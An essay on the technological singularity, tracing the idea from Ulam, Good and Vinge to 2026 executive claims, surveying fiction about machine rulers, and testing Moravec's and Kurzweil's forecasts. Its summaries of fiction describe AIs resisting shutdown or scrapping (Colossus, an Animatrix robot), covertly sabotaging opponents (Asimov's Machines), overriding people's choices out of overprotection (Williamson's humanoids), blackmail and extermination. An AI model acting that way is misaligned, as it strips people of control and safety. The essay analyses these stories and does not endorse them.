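# The singularity and the idea of AI taking control of human affairs: popular hopes and fears, and what philosophers make of them

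## What a singularity is, and what it would mean for machines to take control

The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history, after which the future would depend mainly on machines. The usual explanation is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better AI systems, which then do the same, so that machine intelligence grows faster and faster. This loop, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, is expected to produce superintelligence, a machine intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.

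Whether such machines would also run human affairs is a separate and older question. Novelists were asking it in the nineteenth century, but the argument came only around 1960. The name "singularity" has a different origin.

### Where the word came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, as 1/x does at zero. John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who worked on early computers, seems to have been the first to apply the idea to history. The evidence is a single sentence in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam 1958), a tribute his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote for the American Mathematical Society. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept changing faster and faster. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

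Ulam's paragraph is about whether later generations will continue to value abstract science, which von Neumann doubted. It does not mention intelligent machines, though von Neumann spent part of his last years on a theory of automata. Ulam gives no date for the conversation and puts no quotation marks around the phrase, so the wording may be his own. He had sent a first draft to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in December 1957, with a letter describing it as "written in haste" (Ulam 1957). This is weak evidence that von Neumann conceived the whole idea, though he now gets credit for it, for instance in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*.

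The idea of machines designing better machines came from I. J. Good, a British statistician, who did not use the word "singularity". Stafforini, in *Irving John Good*, quotes a 1959 report in which Good imagines putting a sufficiently good machine to work on designing a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and people would no longer need to work. Good thought the result could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

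The famous version is a few years younger. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers fills in a step. As Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, puts the reasoning, a machine that beats humans at designing machines can design something more intelligent than anything humans could design. Humans designed that machine. So it can design something more intelligent than itself, and its successor can do likewise. (Whether the gains stay large from one generation to the next is another matter, and much of the later dispute is about exactly that.)

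Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". James Barrat, in a book extract on Gizmodo, complains that writers who quote this passage almost always leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good recommends building such a machine: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good ends the paragraph about the last invention, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces in full, by remarking that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

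Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry has no earlier citation for this use. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was worried partly as a writer, because he thought writers could no longer extrapolate honestly to an interstellar future. In his view, a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep its world intelligible.

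Ten years later, Vinge made the case at length at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that are "awake", large networks that wake up along with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also quoted Ulam's sentence, but he thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intellect was the essence of the singularity, and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches.

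### Three meanings

Vinge disagreed with von Neumann about what "singularity" means, and people still use the word for different things. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, sorted views of the singularity into schools. A wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, attaches a name to each school.

One school means accelerating change by "singularity". Its best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up because each advance helps produce the next, while people expect the future to bring only roughly as much change as the past did. A stronger version holds that this growth follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which makes it fairly predictable. Kurzweil therefore predicts human-level machine intelligence by around 2029, as Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained*, and a merging of human and machine intelligence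 by around 2045.

Vinge himself used "singularity" to mean a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Once minds smarter than ours shape events, our models of the future stop working, much as a chimpanzee has no model of a stock exchange. Vinge (2005) later explained that the term requires only that the rules change profoundly and that what comes after is less knowable than what came before, not that anything become infinite.

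In Good's sense, the singularity is an intelligence explosion, a loop in which machines improve machines. This definition implies nothing about the pace of technology in general or about what anyone can foresee.

These claims can conflict. If Kurzweil can predict events in the 2040s from a curve, prediction has not failed, or at least not yet. Von Neumann's remark would describe a horizon even if no machine ever became more intelligent than a person. And an intelligence explosion might last a few years, reach a physical limit and level off, leaving a world that was strange but could still be described. Chalmers takes the explosion as the core sense of the word. He sets aside a looser use (any rapid change with unpredictable results) and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. That seems the right choice, because the explosion would cause the break, while accelerating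 change and the failure of prediction mostly describe how it would look.

Outsiders can also check this meaning, which mattered in the summer of 2026, when technology executives disagreed about whether the singularity had begun. On a podcast published on July 25, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we're now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk had said much the same on X three days before. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said humanity was only in the "foothills". Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia believed that machines had in effect already reached human-level general intelligence, but according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* he dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up".

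In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the psychologist Gary Marcus went through the definitions in turn, found that the world met none of them, and complained that none of the executives had said which one they meant. He is too strict about the accelerating-change sense, since few people would now deny that AI is moving faster than it was. In the horizon sense, people living through a singularity could not tell whether it had happened. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told Business Insider that someone who falls into a black hole crosses the event horizon while everything still seems the same. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter had made nearly the same point in a 2012 journal issue on Chalmers's paper, as summarised in Awret's *Introduction* (2012).

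That leaves the explosion, about which Altman's earlier writing was more careful than his podcast remark. In a June 2025 essay he described a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and said it was not the same as a system that updates its own code completely autonomously. In TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026), two South African commentators disagreed on that question but agreed that self-improvement was the thing to look for.

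### Takeover and handover

An intelligence explosion would not necessarily put machines in control of human affairs. Machines could gain control through a takeover, against people's will, or through a handover, in which people give up control of decisions by choice or by habit. Popular discussion tends to treat the two as the same.

A car's lane-keeping assistant is a small example of a machine acting against a person's wishes. It turns the wheel back when the driver means to cross the line, but the driver can overpower its weak motor or switch it off with a button. People who fear a takeover have in mind roughly the same situation, but with a machine that controls power grids and armies and that people can neither overpower nor switch off.

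Machines can gain control without seizing it, as when a bank lets software decide credit card applications. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, lists a declined application among the outputs of automated decision systems, along with a refusal of bail and the award of a donor organ to another patient. A bank might adopt such software because it is cheap and quick, then have its clerks review only the doubtful cases, until after some years nobody there could tell a customer why an application was declined. Müller adds that if such a system has learned from data, even an expert will typically not know how it arrived at the pattern it uses.

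The border between handing over control and losing it is not sharp. People may hand over a decision they could take back, and find ten years later that they no longer can. The result then differs from a takeover mostly in how it came about. Good's own language shifted from handing over to takeover. In 1959 he wrote that "all the problems of science and technology will be handed over to machines". Late in life, according to the passages of Barrat's book collected by Roanoke College, he thought international competition made it impossible to prevent machines from taking over, and that in his old opening sentence "survival" should read "extinction".

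A singularity could happen without machines either seizing power or being given it. Good's docile machine does all the inventing, so the future depends on it, but people still choose which inventions to use. Vinge thought this arrangement would not last. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also took seriously what he called intelligence amplification, in which people join themselves to computers so closely that they become the superhuman minds, with no separate party to seize power or receive it. He had hoped this route would prove clearly safer but ended up unsure. One of his readers pointed out that amplifying a few individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

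People could also hand control to machines without a singularity. The software that turns down credit cards is nowhere near superintelligent, and a society could hand one decision after another to such programs without an intelligence explosion. A handover could even be a way to prevent a singularity. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed building an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers, to hold off a singularity permanently or until humanity understands how to bring about a safe one.

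### Four answers

Some people say the singularity will save us, and others say it will ruin us. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits, and an end to the human race and an arms race of warring machines among the dangers. Altman expects the singularity to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". Vinge wrote that physical extinction might not even be the scariest outcome, since people might survive in the position that animals now hold among humans. Both hopeful and fearful writers expect machines powerful enough to determine what happens to us, and Good held both views during his life.

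A different answer is that a self-sustaining explosion cannot happen. For example, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) accepts that many of the recent AI-generated proofs in his field are correct but denies that they bring such an explosion any closer. Training an AI system means reducing a measured error, and he asks what error one would reduce to discover algebra or evolution. This shows only that nobody has explained how the explosion would work, though some philosophers have defended the stronger claim that it is impossible.

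On the remaining view, the singularity is a story that we can study to learn about ourselves. Critics who read it this way can point to the religious language of the people who tell it. Vinge ended his 1993 essay with the physicist Freeman Dyson's line that "God is what mind becomes" once it has passed beyond our comprehension, and in 2005 he called the singularity "the apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism", followed by a smiley. In 2011 a *New Yorker* writer found Kurzweil's tone "both ominous and worshipful". A prediction can resemble a religious prophecy and still come true, so this reading does not by itself refute anyone, but it does raise the question of why the same story keeps attracting believers.

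In 2010 Chalmers could still complain that the singularity was discussed mostly in internet forums and popular books. Klainerman recounts that on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon published a warning of human extinction that drew more than 170 million views within days. That October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lectured to economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He published the lecture in *Import AI 477* under a title saying that the singularity had begun (Clark, 2026).

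## Machine rulers in fiction since the nineteenth century

By the time Good explained how machines might far surpass human intelligence, novelists and playwrights had been writing about machines in charge for about a century. Most of their stories use one of three plots. In a revolt, machines rise against the people who made them and seize power. In a guardian story, a machine takes charge to protect people, often because somebody told it to, and it may either seize power or be given it. In a story of dependence, people hand power to machines by relying on them for comfort until they cannot live without them.

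In the oldest stories, machines are servants and weapons rather than rulers. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) traces the idea of intelligent machines back to the *Iliad*, where golden maidens with minds and voices wait on the lame god Hephaestus. In legend, he also made Talos, a bronze giant who patrolled Crete and threw stones at pirates. No one thought of machines as a line of descent with a future of its own until after steam engines and Darwin.

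### Comfort and helplessness

In 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*, under the name Cellarius. It applied Darwin's theory, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. Butler argued that machines had developed from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern* much faster than any animal had changed, with usefulness to people playing the role of natural selection. He asked what creature would succeed man as ruler of the earth, and answered that people were building it themselves.

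In Butler's account, machines become supreme without a fight, as more people every day spend their lives tending and improving them. He expected machines to treat us as we treat horses and dogs. He thought we would probably be better off as their domestic animals than in our present wild state, because they would need our help to breed. Their need for us is a weak guarantee, as he half admitted, because machinery was already helping to make machinery and people wanted it to do more. Butler ends the letter by calling for war to the death against every machine, adding that if this is no longer possible, our servitude has already begun.

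Much of this is a joke. (Butler's example of a vestigial organ is the knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe.) But Butler kept working on the idea, and he recalled in a preface to *Erewhon* (1872) that the letter was the first part of the novel he wrote. In the book, a traveller finds a country without machinery and translates the treatise that persuaded its people to destroy it. The treatise writer is alarmed by how fast machines are turning into something else, though he fears "none of the existing machines". He answers the objection that machines are not conscious by pointing out that the earth was once a hot ball of rock, on which any observer would have thought consciousness impossible. He also rejects the argument that machines only serve us, because a servant can become a master by steps too small to notice. He reckons that people stripped of every machine and all mechanical knowledge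 would die out in six weeks.

His readers scrap every invention of the previous 271 years. They settle on that cutoff after a long argument over whether to spare a mangle used by washerwomen. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, later took the satire seriously. In a 1951 talk he said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" as Butler had described.

Butler says little about what living in this servitude would be like. Forster (1909) describes it in *The Machine Stops*. His people live alone in identical underground cells, where buttons bring food, light, music and a bed, and they see each other only on screens. Vashti, a lecturer, crosses the world by air-ship to visit her son Kuno. On the way she looks down at the Caucasus and then at Greece, finds no ideas in either, and closes the blind. Kuno has climbed to the surface through an old ventilation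 shaft without a permit, and she is ashamed of him.

The Machine gains its power gradually, not through any single decision. As workers get to know their own tasks better, they understand their neighbours' tasks less, until nobody in the world understands the whole Machine. Forster writes that people served it with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". They begin to pray to it. When the music develops a groan, listeners complain, but after a while they hear the groan as part of the tune. Then the beds fail to appear, and the repair committee admits that the repair apparatus itself needs repair.

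The society in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" uses force. It kills babies who look too strong, and it threatens Kuno with expulsion to the surface, which everyone believes to be fatal. Yet the Central Committee only announces changes that it did not cause, and the Machine never shows a purpose of its own. The Machine's breakdown, which would be the happy ending in a story of revolt, kills nearly everyone and leaves only the outcasts on the surface. Forster feared the comfort itself, and he called the story a reaction to one of the earlier heavens of H. G. Wells.

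### Workers who rise

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) provided the model for a creation's revolt, though its creature is flesh and there is only one of him. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), a factory on a remote island grows a whole workforce from artificial living matter and sells the workers around the world. The name "robot", which his brother Josef suggested, comes from *robota*, the Czech word for the forced labour of serfs.

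Helena Glory arrives at the factory on behalf of a humanitarian organisation that wants to liberate the robots. She mistakes Sulla, the manager's secretary, for a human woman, and the manager, Harry Domin, offers to have Sulla cut open to prove that she is a robot. Domin does not consider himself cruel. He believes that robots will make goods so cheap that nobody will have to work, and that people will then live only to perfect themselves.

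Ten years later, human workers have rioted against the robots, and governments have armed robots to put down the riots and then used them as soldiers. Women have stopped having children. At Helena's urging, one of the factory's scientists has made some of the robots more like people, and these lead the revolt. They spare only Alquist, a builder who still works with his hands. But Helena has burned the formula for making robots, so the robots cannot reproduce. According to the synopsis printed with Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, in the last act Alquist discovers a young male and a young female robot with something of Adam and Eve in them, and humanity is about to start again.

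English-speaking audiences saw a gentler play than Czech audiences did. According to *RUR*, a guide to the play on a Seton Hill University site, Paul Selver's translation merged two robots into one character and considerably toned down the ending. A version from the 1990s restored a chilling final speech by the robot Damon.

Čapek was writing three years after the Russian Revolution and two years after a war that had treated men as material, so readers can easily see the robots as the proletariat. He resisted any reading that blamed a single culprit. In 1923 he wrote that the play's idealist, engineer and businessman were each right in his own way, and that he was interested in what happens when people who are right come into conflict. The robots have the best case, since they do all the work and their owners treat them as stock.

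### Guardians

After the atomic bombings of 1945 showed how dangerous a weapon under human control could be, writers began to imagine machines that would protect people from themselves. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), the humanoids are sleek black robots from another planet. Their inventor, after a terrible war, gave them one Prime Directive: to serve and obey, and guard men from harm. When they reach the town where Underhill sells older, clumsier robots, they take over the housework free of charge, and people sign up willingly.

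The humanoids then apply the directive to everyday life. They do the cooking because kitchen knives could cut someone. They consider driving and sport dangerous too, and may not even let people operate door handles. They count unhappiness as harm and treat it with drugs or, in persistent cases, brain surgery. The inventor tries to destroy the central computer and fails. After his operation he is cheerful and doesn't remember why he opposed them. Underhill sits with nothing left to do and, having seen what the machines do to unhappy people, assures them that he is perfectly happy.

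Williamson later said that he wrote the story just after the shadow of the atomic bomb had fallen over science fiction, and that its emotional force probably came from his childhood on an isolated farm, where people he loved overprotected him. The humanoids cause disaster by following their instruction exactly, without malfunctioning or rebelling.

Isaac Asimov was tired of stories in which robots turn on their makers, a plot he called the "Frankenstein complex". He gave his own robots Three Laws. A robot may not harm a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm. It must obey orders that do not conflict with this, and protect itself unless that would break either of the first two laws. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, calls the laws a storytelling device and says that if they "worked perfectly there would be no story".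 That is true of most of Asimov's plots, but Williamson wrote a story about a law that does work perfectly.

In Isaac Asimov's *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), four Machines plan the world's economy and have ended war and unemployment. Then small errors appear, such as a surplus of steel and a canal behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, suspects sabotage by a society that opposes the Machines. (An earlier story leaves open whether Byerley is himself a robot.) The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the Machines are making the errors on purpose. Each error removes an opponent of the Machines from a position of influence while doing as little other damage as possible. The Machines have widened the law against harming a person into a law against harming humanity, and they protect their position because humanity needs them to stay in charge.

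Byerley calls this horrible and Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, though they agree on the facts. Asimov also explains how the Machines became too complex for people to check. Mathematicians designed an artificial brain that helped them design a more complex one, and repeated the step ten times. This is much like the chain of machine designers that Good described nine years later, except that people still take part at every step.

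In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which Joseph Sargent filmed in 1970, the United States gives a computer sole control of its nuclear weapons so that no panicking official can start a war. In the film, its designers seal it inside a mountain. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks to be linked to it. When the two governments cut the link, each computer launches a missile, and the link comes back in time to stop only one of them. Technicians then try to replace the warheads with duds during routine maintenance. Colossus lets them continue for a while, then sets off two missiles in their silos. It has orders to prevent war, and it offers humanity a choice between peace on its own terms and death. It tells its designer that people will come to love it in time.

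The worry also appeared in Soviet film. In *Teens in the Universe* (1974), robots on a distant planet have set out to make the inhabitants happy by removing whatever interferes with happiness. The procedure removes the wish to have children, and the population dies out.

Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, are the main exception to this dread. Vast computers called Minds run the starships and artificial worlds of an interstellar society without money, where people live for centuries, do what they like, and can leave. The Royal Society calls the novels the most sustained attempt in fiction to imagine benevolent government by AI. Banks, a socialist, meant them to be hopeful. In a 1994 essay he explained that the Culture has no slaves who might revolt, as Čapek's robots did, because it leaves drudgery to machines too simple to be conscious and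 makes citizens of machines that can think. He also included the case against the Culture in his fiction. The hero of *Consider Phlebas* fights for its enemies because he cannot bear a civilisation in which machines make the decisions that matter.

### Revolt by network

In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), the American military entrusts its defences to Skynet, a computer system connected to everything. A soldier from the future explains that Skynet reached a new level of intelligence, saw all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. A nuclear war follows, and the machines put survivors in camps, mark them with bar codes and make them load bodies. The film shares its premise with *Colossus*, but Skynet does not aim to protect people, and it runs across the whole network instead of inside a single mountain that people could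 attack.

The Royal Society points out that visual storytelling requires bodies, which makes a computer network hard to film. In *The Terminator*, Skynet can fire every missile in America, but it sends a muscular, man-shaped robot to kill a waitress. Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over* lists the film with *The Matrix*, *RoboCop* and *Battlestar Galactica* as variations on one recurrent scenario, in which intelligent robots set out to destroy or replace humanity. Bostrom attributes the dominance of such plots to "good-story bias". A story in which an AI kills everyone overnight has no hero to follow, and one in which people slowly stop questioning an AI gives a director little to show.

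*The Matrix* (1999), by Lana and Lilly Wachowski, combines revolt with dependence. Nobody in the film knows who started the war between people and machines. People darkened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power, and the machines responded by growing humans in pods, drawing energy from their bodies and keeping their minds busy with a simulation of 1999. Morpheus, who leads a band of escapees, remarks on the irony that people had always depended on machines to survive. As in Butler's bargain, the machines keep people alive because they need them, but the arrangement is crueller. One of the escapees misses the simulation enough to betray his friends for a place back inside it. A companion film, *The Animatrix* (2003), returns to the plot Čapek had used more than eighty years earlier. It traces the war to a household robot that killed its owner to avoid being scrapped, and to people's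 insistence on treating such machines as property.

The best-known works fall into a rough order: human dependence on machines before the First World War, machine revolt after it, machine guardians from the atomic bomb until about 1970, and then revolt again. Exceptions are easy to find. Machines already revolt in *The Wreck of the World* (1889), a forgotten English novel. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, published in the same year as *Colossus*, a computer helps a colony of prisoners win its freedom.

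Recent films draw on the full range of earlier stories about machine rulers. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), a rogue AI called the Entity has filled the internet with so many falsehoods that nobody can trust what they see on a screen, and it is taking over the nuclear powers' arsenals one by one. The American president must decide whether to strike first while she still controls her own missiles. The film takes the weapons from *Colossus* and the network from *The Terminator*, but the flood of convincing fakes is a fear of the 2020s. *Mercy* (2026) is closer to a story of people handing power to a machine. A detective has ninety minutes to convince an AI judge, which he once championed, that he did not murder his wife.

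### Four hopes, four fears

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, the philosopher Stephen Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works, some of them nonfiction, and sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs. They drew the scheme from English-language Western portrayals, a limit that Cave, Coughlan and Dihal state in *Scary Robots* (2019).

- Immortality, the hope for a much longer life, goes with inhumanity, the fear of losing one's identity and becoming more machine than human.
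- Ease is freedom from work. Its counterpart is obsolescence, in which nobody needs you.
- Gratification means that machines fulfil people's desires. The matching fear is alienation, because people who get everything from machines may stop wanting one another, as Vashti has.
- Dominance is power over others with the help of AI, and the fear is an uprising, in which that power turns on its owners.

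The immortality pair rarely appears in stories about machine rulers, probably because it concerns changing people more than governing them. The other three pairs are common, and often appear in the same work. *The Machine Stops*, for example, would fit equally well under ease or gratification.

The paper's more ambitious claim is that control mediates between the hope and the fear in each pair. This seems to mean that people who feel in control of the machines see the hope, and people who feel they have lost control see the fear. Some independent support comes from an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which a researcher presented at a workshop that the Royal Society helped to organise. Control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI. That doesn't establish that control decides how things turn out, but two of the works above are good tests of whether it does.

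In *R.U.R.*, dominance and uprising fit the claim that hopes for intelligent machines turn into fears when people lose control of them. Governments enjoy having robot soldiers until the soldiers stop obeying. But this pair would fit the claim in almost any story, since an uprising is a loss of control. Ease and obsolescence do not fit it. Human births stop while the robots still obey, and Alquist blames the fact that the world no longer needs human labour. The fear of obsolescence comes true even though Domin has kept his promise to free people from work.

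In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, people have ease, gratification and very long lives, but they do not control the Minds, the AIs that run their society, in any sense that would matter in a dispute. They arguably feel in control, since they vote on major questions and can go where they please. Banks undercuts this in *The Player of Games* (1988), where a machine working for the Culture's secret service blackmails a champion game-player into a dangerous mission, and he never learns who arranged it. If feeling in control is enough, people in the Culture may still qualify, but that describes their feelings rather than their actual power. Their lives stay pleasant because the Minds wish them well.

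The word "control" is part of the trouble, because the power to switch off a machine is of little use to people who would die without it. In *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), the free humans live in an underground city where machines clean the water and air. The hero says that people control these machines because they could switch them off. An old councillor agrees, but adds that they would then have to think about their lights, heat and air. Butler's war on the machines has the same problem.

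The pairing of hopes and fears holds up better than the claim about control. Cave and colleagues quote the earlier paper's view that the hopes "contain inherent instabilities", because whatever would fulfil them also makes the bad future possible. Dihal's reason, given in a lecture description, is that a machine needs humanlike qualities to fulfil our hopes, and those qualities also let it choose not to. This fits *R.U.R.*, where the robots revolt after a scientist has made some of them more human, but not Williamson's humanoids, which never choose anything and keep fulfilling the hope until people find it unbearable.

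### Robots as friends

English-language fiction is a poor guide to how everyone imagines intelligent machines. Japan's most famous robot, the hero of Osamu Tezuka's comic *Astro Boy*, which began in 1952, is a child. A scientist builds him to replace his dead son, then sells him to a circus because he will not grow. A kinder professor rescues him, and he spends the series defending people against bad robots and protecting robots from human villains. *Doraemon*, which dates from 1969, stars a robot cat from the twenty-second century who lives with a lazy schoolboy and tries to improve his prospects. Neither robot wants to rule, and each belongs to a family and is at least as likable as the humans around him.

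Attitudes differ in the same direction, with Cave and colleagues noting that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about AI as a friend than their British respondents were. This comparison cannot show whether the stories shaped the attitudes or the reverse. Cave and Dihal went on to study the question more widely in a project that, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, ran from 2018 to 2022 and led to the collection *Imagining AI*, with chapters on Japan, South Korea and China.

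The contrast has limits, since Japanese writers use the other plots too. In *Nobita and the Tin Labyrinth* (1993), a *Doraemon* film, the people of another planet have built a robot that can think for itself and invent new technology. It rebels and imprisons them, and Doraemon and his friends have to free them.

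## The hope that superior machines will solve human problems

Butler expected people to end up as the domestic animals of their machines, and he called for war to prevent it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, looked forward to something similar. In his 1993 essay *The Age of Robots*, he predicted that robots would take over all necessary work in the twenty-first century, and he called what would follow "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". His later book *Robot* also describes a less comfortable future, which The Futurist (1999) highlighted in its review. Robots would be so far ahead of us that we might live like animals in a nature reserve, or like pets.

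Moravec and Kurzweil attached numbers and dates to the hope, and a reader in 2026 can check some of them.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated how fast a computer must be to match a brain. He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written vision programs that do a similar job. He reckoned that the retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 100 trillion instructions a second.

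As a check he used Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It ran at about a thirtieth of that speed, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could bring a thirtieth of his brainpower to bear on chess. (This is close to circular, since nobody had measured Kasparov's share.)

Moravec then derived the date from the price of computers. He thought nobody would waste a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer on imitating one person when millions of people were available. Human-like machines would come only when the hardware cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. He believed the programs would follow the hardware. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he blamed the slow progress of AI between 1960 and 1990 on shrinking budgets, which had kept researchers' computers at roughly the power of an insect's nervous system. He was more cautious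 about finished robots, predicting in *Rise of the Robots* that they would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

The hardware arrived roughly when Moravec predicted. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, does about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second. Moravec also foresaw that a big machine could learn once and pass the result on to many smaller ones, which is more or less how companies now build and sell language models. But he didn't expect companies to spend billions of dollars on supercomputers for a purpose he thought wasteful. They did so because one trained model can serve millions of customers. This spending is a large part of why programs that rival people at intellectual work came decades before 2050.

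### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, goes further and proposes a law of history. He thinks technology continues evolution, and that change accelerates in both. His best evidence is a chart of 49 calculating machines, beginning with those that tabulated the 1890 US census. The computing speed that $1,000 could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the end of the century.

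Kurzweil also offers a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing speed that a fixed sum buys and W the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, because engineers use computers to design computers. Then dW/dt = kW, and both quantities grow exponentially. If spending on computers, N, also grows exponentially, the equation becomes dW/dt = kNW, and the doubling time keeps shrinking, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. (The formula he prints has only t squared in the exponent, which grows more slowly, but his equation does give double exponential growth.) The model depends on the assumption that twice as much computing produces new knowledge twice as fast, which people still dispute.

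Exponential growth usually ends, as when rabbits reach a new continent and eat all the grass. Kurzweil accepts that this happens to any single technology, which follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all. But he argues that when one technology stops improving, another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes and integrated circuits did from single transistors. Shrinking transistors were the fifth such technology in his chart, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth.

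Past replacements are decent evidence that engineers will find another, but they don't guarantee it. The law also seems hard to refute, since Kurzweil's defenders could describe any slowdown as the flat stretch between two curves. Fisher and Severini (2025) note in *Making AI Inevitable* that Kurzweil traces the same acceleration all the way back to the Big Bang and calls the singularity our destiny. They compare him to an earlier thinker, the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal extraction. Adams later predicted that progress would become a straight line to infinity by 2025, but coal extraction did not keep doubling at that pace.

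### Kurzweil's dates in late 2026

Kurzweil put the brain at 20,000 trillion calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second for each connection. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010, and IBM's Sequoia did so in 2012. He expected $1,000 to buy that speed by about 2023, which was much too early. For the same money, the graphics card that roughly meets Moravec's figure is several hundred times too slow to meet Kurzweil's. Even with the less precise arithmetic that many AI programs can use, it is more than ten times too slow. Computing power per dollar has therefore grown more slowly than the yearly doubling he started from, although his law required the growth to speed up.

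Kurzweil's forecasts about software were more accurate. He never thought that fast hardware would be enough, and in 2001 he wrote that computers would read with understanding by the 2010s and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. Language models arrived a few years later than he predicted and learned in roughly that way. But the route he found most compelling was to copy the brain, using robots the size of blood cells to scan it from inside by 2030, and language models were developed with almost no use of brain scans.

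*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay on a University of Southern California site, quotes the famous prediction that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". For mathematics, that date now looks cautious. Klainerman recounts that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts, including work on several of the field's most famous problems. That July, Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won the Fields Medal, had predicted that machines would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and would propose good conjectures and definitions as well as proofs.

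Klainerman calls that prediction irresponsible. He points out that Niels Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree, but that Évariste Galois later explained why, and his theory was the one that transformed algebra. Klainerman is right that a proof can settle a question without explaining much, but it is less clear why machines that now find such proofs could not also find the explanations.

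But "everything" includes repairing a boiler and looking after a toddler, and machines are still far behind people at that kind of work. Kurzweil's prediction has three years left, and if it fails, it will probably be because of physical work rather than mathematics. His date for the singularity itself is 2045, and he defines it as a billionfold increase in human intelligence as people merge with their machines. By that definition the singularity has hardly begun, despite what Altman and Musk say.

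Kurzweil wrote that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the world would make a century of progress, at the 2001 rate, in 25 years. Those 25 years are now over. Computing can be measured in calculations per dollar, but progress in general has no unit, so nobody can check whether he was right.

### The singularitarians

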